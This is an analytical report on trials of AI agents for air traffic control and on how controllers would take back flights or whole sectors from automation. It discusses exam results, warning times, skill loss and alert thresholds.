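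The agents had an easier task than the trainees in some respects. The team left out radio communication and what the course calls human factors, such as recovering from mistakes. Researchers could switch off the wind if an agent couldn't handle it. They also fixed the agreements with neighbouring sectors in advance, so an agent had to deliver each aircraft at the agreed level but did not have to negotiate a conflict with a neighbour.

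To check whether instructors judged machines differently from people, at least seven instructors independently scored each of 19 recorded runs, some by trainees and some by agents. Their rankings had an average correlation of 0.59 (1 is perfect agreement), and they agreed about as well on the agents as on the trainees. A borderline grade may still depend on the instructor, which is a good reason to have a separate assessor.

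| Agent and exam date | Safety | Controlling | Planning | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | fail | fail | fail | pass |
| Hawk, January 2025 | fail | fail | fail | fail |
| Hawk, August 2025 | fail | pass | pass | pass |

In January, three of Hawk's aircraft missed their exit levels, one of them by so much that it affected two sectors above. The developers then changed Hawk's rules to give exit levels more priority, detect conflicts earlier and move aircraft into position in good time. In August, every aircraft left at its agreed level.

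Neither agent passed on safety, although the assessors recorded no losses of separation for either. Trainees learn to ensure separation, which means giving clearances that remain safe even if they never give another. Suppose Hawk clears C to 37,000 feet because C is predicted to be above A before their paths cross. If C climbs more slowly than predicted and nobody steps in, the two aircraft may come too close. An assessor counted six cases in which Hawk failed to ensure separation, and one unsafe clearance.

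The stricter standard is useful because the exam is short. An agent that lost separation once every 2.3 hours, the rate in NASA's 2010 simulation, would still have about an even chance of getting through 90 minutes without a loss. An examiner would therefore learn very little from counting losses and much more from looking at how each clearance could go wrong.

### Processing power or the rules

Richard Cannon, who leads the research at NATS, said in CANSO's interview *Exploring the potential of AI* that one agent failed in the first exams after struggling with long-term planning and teamwork. The team had to limit how far ahead the agent could plan so that it could keep up with the exam in real time. He thought that the agent's method and logic were sound and that the problem was processing power. He said the team would make the code faster and test the agent again.

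Cannon doesn't name the agent. His description fits Falcon better than Hawk, because Falcon has to plan for many aircraft together, while Hawk plans only the next clearance. But the match is uncertain, because Falcon was satisfactory only in coordination, which is presumably what Cannon means by teamwork.

Processing power is at most part of the explanation. Carvell and colleagues report a second exam only for Hawk, which improved after its developers changed its logic. A faster computer would not necessarily improve the safety grades, because an agent that accepts any plan without a predicted loss of separation will keep failing to ensure separation, however quickly it plans. Its developers would have to build the stricter standard into the rules or the optimisation, as Mallard's developers are trying to do with their test for lost radio contact.

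Controllers were also critical in later sessions. *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, November 2026) reported how controllers reacted while watching Hawk and Falcon run a simulated sector. The screen marked the aircraft that each agent treated as relevant to a flight and also showed Falcon's plans. The controllers often judged that the agents fell short of good controlling. Hawk had treated one aircraft as a problem because another was catching up with it at 12 knots, a rate at which gaining 5 miles takes 25 minutes. Hawk also kept another aircraft on assigned headings when it could have returned to its own route, which a controller called "over controlling".

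So Hawk seemed too cautious to these controllers, although the examiners had criticised it for leaving too little margin. Both criticisms can be right if Hawk's rules call for caution in the wrong places. Falcon's complete plans gave the controllers more to judge, but one said there was "a lot to interpret". Procter and colleagues call their findings preliminary and don't give the number of controllers, so the sessions are better evidence of the kinds of mistakes the agents make than of how often they occur.

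### Recorded traffic in London Middle

Medway is fictional, but the team has also tried an agent on real traffic patterns. Karp and Iannotta describe a separate trial in which the most advanced agent at the time controlled recorded traffic in the London Middle sector, between 20,000 and 30,000 feet. Human controllers directed the recorded traffic in London Upper, the sector above it, and afterwards commented on the agent's work.

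The Turing Institute called the results "promising". Karp and Iannotta give no figures for traffic, losses of separation or interventions, so readers cannot compare the agent's performance with its exam results or with NASA's automation. Controllers' feedback also helped the developers correct the twin. Thomas gave the example of controllers objecting that an aircraft would not have entered at a certain place, or that a sector had the wrong shape.

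The arrangement is still interesting because it puts an automated sector next to a human one. In the example sector, C would climb from the agent's airspace into the human's at 30,000 feet. If A was in the way above, the human might want C to stay lower for a while, and the agent would have to find room for it. A trial like this could show whether the human and the agent can change an agreed level in time. Judging that would require knowing how many flights needed such a change and who proposed it.

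The simulation tests the agent less well at boundaries where the traffic on the other side is recorded. Suppose the agent sends aircraft D across the southern boundary lower and earlier than the controllers did on the day. Aircraft F, climbing on the other side, still follows its recorded track. A real controller might have kept F lower, so the simulation can show a conflict that a controller would have prevented. It can also hide the extra work the agent causes in the neighbouring sector, because no one there has to do it.

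### The shadow trial planned for 2026

In 2026, the team planned to run a shadow trial in which an agent would receive live information about the traffic over Britain. The agent would instruct only digital aircraft, while controllers at the London centre kept directing the real ones. Data would flow only out of the operations room, and controllers would not act on the agent's clearances. The researchers would then compare the agent's decisions with the controllers'.

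It is unclear whether the trial has taken place. In January 2026, Keane and colleagues still listed it as an aim and said the ability to handle live one-way data was being developed, although Pepper and colleagues described a live feed as already available. NATS's *Award winning AI research for the future of UK airspace* (March 2026) doesn't mention a shadow trial, and neither does NATS's account of showing the project to other European air traffic organisations in June or the November paper by Procter and colleagues. None of them contains results from live traffic. The project was due to end in 2026, according to Silicon UK's *UK Researchers Develop Train AI To Aid Air-Traffic Controllers*.

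In autumn 2025, NATS also used a platform based on the digital twin to assess applicants for controller training (NATS, 2026).

If the shadow trial goes ahead, its main advantage will be a large amount of ordinary traffic, with late flights, changing winds and gaps in the data that no exam designer chose. Like the exam, it would be harmless, since a bad clearance would affect only a digital aircraft. But comparing the agent with the controller becomes difficult once their decisions differ. For example, the agent might stop the digital C at 34,000 feet while the controller turns the real C and lets it climb. Ten minutes later the real C would be level at 37,000 feet and the digital C would be somewhere else, so the agent and the controller would be dealing with different traffic.

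The researchers could move the digital aircraft back to the real positions every few minutes. The agent and the controller would then start each decision from the same situation, but the agent would never have to deal with the later effects of its own decisions, because the controller would in effect keep correcting them. The researchers could instead let the digital sector run without resets. That would test the agent's planning, but the traffic would be increasingly simulated, and neighbouring controllers would be responding to the real aircraft, not the digital ones. A useful trial would probably need both methods.

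The trial would also have to be long. Even 1,000 hours without a loss of separation, about six weeks in a sector open day and night, would show with 95 percent confidence only that the agent's losses occur less often than about once in 330 hours. The twin can simulate 1,000 hours of a single sector in less than a day, at 50 times normal speed, but the result depends on how well the twin imitates aircraft and pilots. Live traffic is therefore more useful for checking the twin than for counting rare failures.

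### Limits without a handback procedure

A shadow trial of this kind cannot test how controllers take back control from an agent, because they never give it up. They know the traffic, have chosen its current headings and levels, and need no warning if the agent fails. A controller taking over from an agent that had been running the sector would have none of these advantages. The London Middle trial doesn't test this either, since the human controllers had their own sector to run and, as far as Karp and Iannotta describe it, were not standing by to take over the agent's sector.

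The team could study this in the digital twin. Pepper and colleagues explain that controllers can intervene in an agent's simulation and take over individual aircraft. But neither the exam nor Procter's sessions measured how quickly or how well anyone did so.

Keane and colleagues place the agents between EASA's levels 2 and 3 because they can choose and carry out actions with some possibility of human override. The project has not published a common set of scope conditions for the agents or a procedure for handing a sector back. The exam lists the skills that examiners test but doesn't specify when an agent must stop.

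Mallard comes closest to having a predefined scope. Kent and colleagues assume that aircraft obey their clearances and stay within 1 mile of their lanes, that the lanes remain usable, and that there is no severe weather or system failure. If these assumptions break down, control would go back to human controllers or to other tools. Some of the assumptions would be easy to turn into scope conditions. For example, software could continuously check that aircraft are within 1 mile of their lanes. Mallard's outer lanes are 7 miles apart, so two aircraft that each stray by up to 1 mile towards the other still have the required 5 miles between them. "Severe weather" would first need a definition. Kent and colleagues also don't specify how much warning the controller would get, or whether the controller would take back only a straying aircraft or the whole sector. Maastricht's plan for ARGOS covers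 the second point by letting the controller take a single flight.

If Mallard cannot find a solution to a conflict, its emergency measure is to send both aircraft immediately to unoccupied levels, ignoring their exit conditions, and alert a human controller. In the example sector, A and C might end up safely apart but at the wrong levels for entering the next sector. The controller would then have to learn the traffic, arrange new exit levels and solve a problem that the software could not. The developers count any use of this measure as a failure in their tests, which is sensible for grading the agent but leaves the controller's part untested.

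A live trial would also need someone with the authority to stop it. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control*, a teaching case, describes an imagined trial in London airspace in which the agent only recommends clearances, a controller can override each one, and a safety officer watches. Even with these safeguards, the case leaves open who may halt the trial and on what grounds. It also raises the possibility that a controller who mostly approves good recommendations will gradually lose track of the traffic and be slow to notice a bad one.

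## What happens when control returns to the controller

Control can return for four reasons: a flight no longer meets the conditions for automation, the automation cannot solve a conflict, the controller intervenes, or the automation fails. The reason largely determines how many flights the controller gets back and how much warning there is.

| Trigger | Example | What returns | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
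| A flight fails a scope condition | C will pass within 10 miles of B | usually that flight | minutes, or none if the datalink drops |
| The automation cannot solve a conflict | other traffic occupies every level that would separate A and C | the flights in the conflict | minutes if the software detects it early |
| The controller intervenes | the controller wants to turn D around a storm | the flights the controller picks | the controller chooses the moment |
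| The automation fails | the program that sends clearances crashes | every automated flight | possibly none |

A flight that fails a scope condition can usually return to the controller alone. If one flight loses its datalink, the controller needs to take back only that flight and can speak to its pilots. But some conditions affect many flights at once. A line of storms could put half the sector's flights out of scope within minutes, and the controller would then face something close to a whole-sector return, even though each flight failed individually.

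When automation can't solve a conflict, the controller takes back at least two flights. NASA's software returned only the conflicts whose solutions exceeded its limits. This keeps the number of returned flights small, but the conflicts that do return have no easy solutions. If the controller has to move a third aircraft to make room for one of the first two, the controller must take that aircraft back too, or it may end up in a conflict where the controller handles one aircraft and the software handles the other.

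Control returns most easily when the controller intervenes, because the controller has already looked at the flight. In Maastricht's plan for ARGOS, an intervention returns a single flight to the controller, whereas Europe's rule for level 4 could apply to the whole sector.

When the automation fails, the controller takes back everything it was handling, but is better placed if only selected flights were automated. In a sector with 30 flights, half of them automated, the controller might already be responsible for every conflict between an automated flight and a manual one. A failure then adds the 105 pairs in which both flights were automated. If the whole sector had been automated, the controller would take on all 435 pairs at once.

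In the other three cases the automation still works, so it can keep controlling a flight until the controller accepts it, much as a controller going off duty stays until a colleague has taken over. If the automation fails, the aircraft keep following their last clearances. The controller then has more time if the automation gave only clearances that stay safe without further instructions, as NATS's trainees do.

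### Fifteen miles a minute

Two aircraft meeting head-on at 450 knots each close at 900 knots, or 15 nautical miles a minute. A warning eight minutes before they lose separation therefore comes while they still have 120 nautical miles to close, compared with 30 for the two-minute warning from Short-Term Conflict Alert (STCA).

Aircraft cover part of that distance while the controller learns the traffic. *Towards Human-Automation Teamwork in Shared En-Route Air Traffic Control* (de Rooij, Tisza and colleagues, 2022) describes how a Maastricht controller takes over at the start of a shift. The outgoing controller gives a short briefing on matters such as weather, active military areas, flights that need extra attention and flights already redirected to solve a conflict. The incoming controller forms a picture of the traffic and a plan for the sector within one or two minutes. Automation handing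 back a sector would have to give the same briefing, and it probably couldn't answer questions.

Aircraft also take time to respond. The controllers in de Rooij's second experiment were used to waiting up to a minute after giving a clearance to see the aircraft act on it, and they found the simulator's ten-second delay too short. The table adds up the steps for a conflict that the controller solves by having one aircraft climb or descend 1,000 feet at 2,000 feet a minute. The 45 seconds for finding a solution come from a NASA experiment described below.

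| Step | One conflict returns | Whole sector returns |
|---|---|---|
| Learn the traffic | none | 120 seconds |
| Understand the conflict, choose a clearance and send it | 45 seconds | 45 seconds |
| Wait for the aircraft to respond | 60 seconds | 60 seconds |
| Change level by 1,000 feet | 30 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Total | 135 seconds | 255 seconds |
| Distance covered at 900 knots | 34 miles | 64 miles |
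| Left over from an 8-minute warning | 345 seconds | 225 seconds |
| Left over from a 2-minute warning | 15 seconds short | 135 seconds short |

Eight minutes is enough time to deal with an urgent conflict whether the controller takes back the whole sector or only selected flights, though a whole-sector return leaves less than four minutes for any other developing conflict. Two minutes is too short in both cases. A controller in a hurry could save time by calling the pilots on the radio or moving both aircraft. After a whole-sector return, the controller could also deal with the urgent conflict before learning the rest of the traffic, but might then send an aircraft to a level that another one is using.

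Controllers cope with two-minute STCA warnings today, but this is a poor guide to how they would cope after a return of control. De Rooij explains that today they have usually either recognised the conflict and started to resolve it before the alarm sounds, or they consider the alarm premature. After a return of control, the alarm could be their first sign of the problem.

Prediction errors make this worse because they can both prevent the automation from solving a conflict and shorten the controller's warning, as they did in NASA's 2010 simulation. If the automation returns only the conflicts it can't solve, controllers would therefore tend to receive the hardest ones latest.

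Homola and colleagues asked the controllers in that simulation whether they should become responsible when they intervened in a conflict. Sixteen of the 18 responses were yes and the other two were blank. Some controllers, however, added conditions in their comments. One wrote that if the computer gives only "a minute or two" to resolve the situation, responsibility is "a VERY grey area". Another did not see how anyone could blame a controller for a conflict with no way out.

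### Flights that appear from nowhere

De Rooij designed an experiment around the worst kind of mixed conflict, in which a controller doesn't notice an automated flight until it gets in the way of a manual one. Ten Maastricht controllers, with an average of 20 years' experience, looked at still pictures of an artificial sector 80 miles across. Each picture first showed two to four flights under their control. They judged whether any were in conflict and cleared each flight to its exit level, or to a safe level near it. Then one or two automated flights appeared, and the controllers had to check for conflicts again and correct any clearance that was no longer safe.

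Each controller worked through 15 scenarios three times. The researchers rotated or mirrored the pictures, or shifted the flight levels, so nobody would recognise them. The times below are medians based on each controller's fastest attempt, so they show what an experienced person can do under good conditions.

| New flights | Flights already seen | Time to judge the picture |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1.5 seconds |
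| 3 | 0 | 2.5 seconds |
| 4 | 0 | 3.6 seconds |
| 1 | 2 | 1.3 seconds |
| 1 | 3 | 2.0 seconds |
| 1 | 4 | 1.6 seconds |
| 2 | 2 | 3.4 seconds |
| 2 | 3 | 3.4 seconds |

Once the controllers knew the first flights, the time they took depended more on the number of new flights than on the total. Across all scenarios, they took 1.7 seconds with one new flight and 3.4 seconds with two. Eye tracking suggests this is because they remembered enough of the traffic to check only the flights that a new one might affect. In one scenario, all ten controllers looked at the new flight within about 0.3 seconds, and seven never looked again at a known flight that was safely at another level.

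The known flights still took some effort. Controllers took more than twice as long to judge two new flights among two known ones as two new flights alone, presumably because they had to compare the new flights with the known ones as well as with each other. But only one scenario had this combination, so its layout may also have affected the time.

These results suggest that taking back a whole sector is much harder than taking back one flight, although the experiment did not test this. A controller can fit one returning flight into an existing mental picture of the traffic, but when a whole sector returns, nearly every flight may be new. In the experiment's pictures where every flight was new, each additional flight added about a second, so at that rate a controller would need about half a minute to judge 30 flights. If the time instead grows with the number of pairs of flights, which rises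 faster, 30 flights would take about three minutes. Both figures are crude extrapolations from pictures of no more than four flights. Controllers spend one or two minutes on a shift handover, which falls between the two estimates.

Taking back control in a real sector could be easier or harder than in the experiment. A controller supervising an automated sector has probably glanced at some of the flights, so they wouldn't all be new. But the controllers in the experiment knew that new flights would appear, had studied the other flights moments before, and had nothing else to do. In a real sector, an automated flight may cause trouble 20 minutes after the controller last thought about the aircraft it affects. The experiment also measured how quickly controllers judged the traffic situation, but could not reliably separate that from the time they spent working out a solution.

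### A screen with no traffic

A NASA experiment in May 2015 came closer to testing a whole-sector return, as Mercer, Gabets and colleagues report in *How Important is Conflict Detection to the Conflict Resolution Task?* Eight retired controllers each ran a high-altitude sector that held up to 18 aircraft in normal traffic and 22 in heavier traffic. In one condition, they looked for conflicts themselves. In the other, the screen showed no aircraft until software found a conflict. Then all the traffic appeared, with the two conflicting aircraft highlighted, and the controller had to separate them.

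| Measure, in one-hour runs | Controller looks for conflicts | Traffic hidden until a conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Average time from detection to clearance | 68 seconds | 45 seconds |
| Cleared within 30 seconds | 53% | 51% |
| Workload on a scale of 1 to 6, normal / heavier traffic | 2.5 / 3.1 | 1.7 / 2.1 |
| Average time to answer a question about the traffic correctly | 6.1 seconds | 7.1 seconds |

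Controllers responded faster on average when they hadn't seen the traffic beforehand, but the difference was not statistically significant. They answered questions about the traffic about as accurately in both conditions, and hiding the traffic slowed their correct answers by only about a second. An earlier analysis that also included 20-minute runs suggested the opposite. Controllers sent 59 percent of their clearances within 30 seconds when they looked for conflicts themselves, compared with 49 percent when the software did. With eight participants, it is hard to tell which analysis is more accurate.

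The 45-second figure may make the hidden-traffic condition look better than it was. When controllers searched for conflicts themselves, timing started when they typed in that they had seen one, and they may then have attended to other aircraft before solving it. With the screen blank, they had little else to do. The display also went blank again as soon as the conflict was gone, so a controller who had turned an aircraft couldn't see when to turn it back without switching the traffic on by hand. Mercer and colleagues suggest that this led controllers to use simple, crude solutions more often, such as level changes, which are quicker to finish.

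The experiment was also easier than a real return of control. The controllers resolved every conflict during the hour, so they saw the traffic repeatedly and stayed in practice. The software showed them which two aircraft to look at, and the rest of the sector needed no immediate attention. A controller who gets a sector back after a computer failure may have none of these advantages.

### When nobody asks for help

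Automation can't hand back a problem it hasn't detected. In *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) tested experienced controllers in simulated "free flight", where pilots choose their own paths and are mainly responsible for staying apart. The controllers had software to help them spot conflicts and were to intervene only if separation fell below a set value.

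In the first experiment, reliable software improved the controllers' performance and reduced their mental workload. In the second, the software was inaccurate, and the controllers were better at detecting a particular conflict when they worked without it, so relying on the software made them worse at finding what it had missed. The experiments tested a detection aid, not automation that issues clearances, but a controller who leaves more to the automation has even less reason to keep checking.

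De Rooij cites a 2016 study by Martin and colleagues in which full automation of an air traffic control task led to worse overall performance than an intermediate level involving both human and machine. This result counts against his argument against intermediate levels. He favours what Young and Stanton call the "cliff edge" principle, under which people keep a function until the automation can perform it without their help. The result and the principle are easier to reconcile when only selected flights are automated, because the controller stays busy with the others. But a busy controller isn't necessarily watching the automated flights, as the surprise conflict in the "sea of blue aircraft" showed.

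The Delft researchers excluded automation failures from their experiments, but something like one occurred by accident. In the second experiment, under the flow rule, an automated flight did not make a climb that the automation had instructed, and a yellow "LVL" warning appeared in the flight's label. De Rooij did not measure the fourteen controllers' responses, but most seemed surprised and did not immediately understand whether the automation, the pilot or the simulator was at fault.

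The cause of the problem determines how much the controller should take back. If the pilots missed a message, a radio call to one aircraft is enough, but if the automation has stopped sending clearances, every flight under its control needs attention. A warning that describes only the symptom leaves the controller to work out the cause while time is running out.

### Skills without practice

A controller who has enough time and understands the problem still needs the skill to solve it, and that skill can fade without practice. De Rooij cites Kenny and Li (2022), in which controllers reported that their skills had eroded during the pandemic, when traffic was at historic lows. The controllers then had to spend more time in the simulator to stay proficient with heavy traffic.

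The drop in traffic during the pandemic is an imperfect comparison with automation because controllers still handled every flight themselves. They kept some practice at everyday tasks and mainly lost practice at managing many aircraft at once. A controller supervising a fully automated sector might lose practice at both. The evidence is also self-reported, so it doesn't measure how much controllers' skills declined.

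Automating only selected flights should protect controllers' skills better than automating a whole sector, especially if controllers keep the climbing and descending flights. They would then keep practising on the traffic that automation is most likely to return. But they might lose the ability to manage a full sector, because they would never handle all the flights at once. Simulator training could fill the gap, but it would take controllers away from live traffic. A centre that justified automation by its staff savings would have to subtract those training hours from the savings.

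The Delft experiments were too short to show how fast this happens. De Rooij recommends longer studies with several days of training, because some effects of automation, such as boredom, take a long time to appear.

### What the remedies cost

Earlier alerts are the most direct way to give a controller more time. Maastricht's near-term conflict alert, which follows each flight's cleared route, can warn four, six or eight minutes ahead, and each controller chooses the setting. At a closing speed of 900 knots, those warning times correspond to 60, 90 and 120 nautical miles.

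Flagging conflicts early also means more alerts about conflicts that would have gone away. Wind or a clearance for another flight may remove a conflict without anyone acting on it, so controllers in large sectors often wait. Controllers in the second Delft experiment liked the early flags for mixed conflicts, but some wanted to mute flags they could tell weren't urgent, for instance because one aircraft would descend well before the crossing point. A mute button would reduce unnecessary alerts but could also hide a conflict if the descent came late.

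Another remedy is to keep a minimum number of flights under manual control, which De Rooij suggests as protection against boredom and skill loss. The controller would also already have a picture of part of the traffic when control of other flights returned. However, in quiet periods the controller would get basic flights that the automation could have handled. A percentage minimum, such as the 25 percent in Verkade's allocator, would also provide little practice at night. With eight flights, it would guarantee the controller only two, hardly enough to maintain skills.

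A centre could instead enlarge each controller's airspace so that they always have enough difficult flights. But controllers hold licences for particular sectors, and a larger area means more local procedures to remember. It would also contain more automated flights that the controller would have to take back after a failure.

De Rooij proposes a limit on the total number of flights, including automated ones, because any of them could have an emergency or a pilot with a request. This limit matters even more if the automation fails. In earlier NASA simulations, controllers became much worse at detecting and resolving conflicts when traffic exceeded about 1.5 times normal levels without substantial automation, or about twice normal levels with it.

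Suppose one controller can handle 20 flights by hand, and each flight takes 12 minutes to cross the sector. If the automation fails with 30 flights in the sector and the centre immediately stops new ones from entering, two or three flights leave every minute and the number falls to 20 in about four minutes. With 60 flights, it takes eight minutes, and the controller starts with three times the manageable load. In both cases, neighbouring sectors have to hold or reroute the flights that were about to enter.

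A cap of 20 flights would avoid this but give up the extra capacity that justified automation. Thirty flights might be acceptable if a second controller could step in quickly and the automation had left the flights on clearances that stayed safe for several minutes. Sixty would require a backup system that almost never fails at the same time as the main one, because no reasonable number of people could learn the traffic in time.

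Designers can also make the automation fail in steps instead of all at once. If the program that chooses solutions stops working, conflict detection can still show the controller where the conflicts are. If the datalink fails, the software can still propose clearances for the controller to read out. De Rooij writes that pilots already drop to a lower level of automation in abnormal conditions.

Each intermediate step has to be tested, and controllers have to practise it. In the NASA simulator study *Human/automation response strategies in tactical conflict situations* (Homola, Mercer and colleagues, 2009), controllers faced last-minute conflicts at two and three times current traffic, with and without TSAFE, the program that turns aircraft away from each other.

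More steps also give the controller more to keep track of. Pilots sometimes lose track of which level of automation is active, a problem known as mode confusion. A controller who believes the software is still resolving conflicts when it is only detecting them may wait for a clearance that the software will not issue. Two or three steps that look clearly different on the screen may therefore be safer than six that make fuller use of the automation's remaining abilities.

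### Moving flights when the controller is busy

Software could also change the allocation according to the controller's workload. De Rooij summarises a study of professional controllers by Di Flumeri and colleagues (2019), who estimated workload from eye movements and from brain activity recorded by electroencephalography (EEG). Every five minutes, the system either changed the level of automation or kept it the same. Controllers' performance and satisfaction improved.

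The system had only two levels to choose from, so the active one was often too high or too low. It also made a decision only every five minutes. Two aircraft closing at 900 knots cover 75 miles in that time, so a surge of work could begin and end between two decisions. With more frequent decisions, the system would catch such a surge, but it would also react to brief peaks that the controller could have handled alone.

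Measuring the controller's workload is of limited help with a flight that has just returned. If the automation gave B back because it could not handle it, it can relieve a busy controller only by taking other flights. For example, when A and C return together, the software could offer to take E, which is level and has no conflict, provided that E has datalink. De Rooij sees this temporary offloading as a possible use of workload measurements. It works only if the controller still has easy flights to hand over, which is not the case when every basic flight is already automated.

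Controllers may also object to wearing electrodes throughout a shift. De Rooij mentions judging the quality of controllers' decisions from their clearances instead. This avoids the equipment but may detect overload only after it has affected the work.

A simpler option is to let controllers decide when to change the allocation. The FAA and others recommend this over a fixed level of automation, and Rieth and colleagues' 2024 study of 126 professional controllers supports it, according to de Rooij. But choosing takes effort too, and people tend to keep the interesting tasks even when the automation would do them better. Software could combine the two approaches by suggesting a swap and leaving the decision to the controller. That would suit the controllers in the SAINTEX experiments, who disliked an algorithm they could not overrule. However, a very busy controller may not have time to read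 the suggestion.

### Where to set the threshold

A rule that uses a prediction to decide which flights the automation handles needs a threshold, and any threshold produces some errors. Suppose predictions of how close two aircraft will pass can be wrong by up to 4 miles when made eight minutes ahead, and by up to 1 mile when made three minutes ahead. Aircraft B stays with the automation as long as its predicted distance from other traffic is above the threshold.

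To catch every case in which flight B will pass within 5 miles of another aircraft, a check made eight minutes ahead must return B to the controller if it is predicted to pass within 9 miles. Some flights predicted to pass 8 miles from another will actually pass 12 miles away, so they are returned needlessly. The controller still has to look at each one, understand why it came back and decide to do nothing. At 45 seconds each, ten such returns an hour would take seven and a half minutes. The controller may also start to accept returned flights without looking at them properly.

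A looser threshold of 6 miles causes fewer needless returns, but some necessary ones come late. If the software predicts that the aircraft will pass 7 miles apart when they will really pass 3 miles apart, B stays with the automation. The error may become clear only three minutes ahead, when the prediction has improved to between 2 and 4 miles. By the figures used earlier, a controller who gets back a single conflict needs 135 of the 180 seconds left, which is just enough time, but one who gets back the whole sector needs 255 seconds and is already too late.

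The right threshold therefore depends on how much traffic returns to the controller. If a breach returns one flight to a controller who already knows the surrounding traffic, a centre can set a looser threshold and interrupt the controller less often. Returning a whole sector requires a strict threshold, but each needless return is then far more disruptive. A centre could avoid this problem by returning only the affected flights while the automation still works, and the whole sector only when it fails.

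Better predictions reduce both kinds of error. If the error in predictions eight minutes ahead fell from 4 miles to 2, a 7-mile threshold would catch every dangerous case that the 9-mile threshold caught before. The same reasoning supports larger thresholds for climbing and descending flights than for level ones, since their predictions are worse.

Separate thresholds for leaving and re-entering the scope keep a flight near the limit from switching back and forth between controller and automation. In the table, one version of the rule uses a single threshold of 10 miles. The other returns flight B to the controller below 10 miles and hands it back to the automation only above 12.

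| Time | Predicted distance | One threshold | Separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | 11 miles | automation | automation |
| 12:01 | 9 miles | human | human |
| 12:02 | 10.5 miles | automation | human |
| 12:03 | 9.5 miles | human | human |
| 12:04 | 11 miles | automation | human |
| 12:05 | 13 miles | automation | automation |

Control of B changes four times with one threshold and twice with two. Each change avoided means the controller doesn't have to work out again who is responsible for B, and there is one less moment when the controller and the automation might both act or neither might. But with two thresholds, the controller keeps B for four minutes instead of two. If the gap between the thresholds is too wide, the controller keeps flights that have become easy, and the manual share can gradually rise during a busy hour until the controller has little capacity to take back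 another flight.
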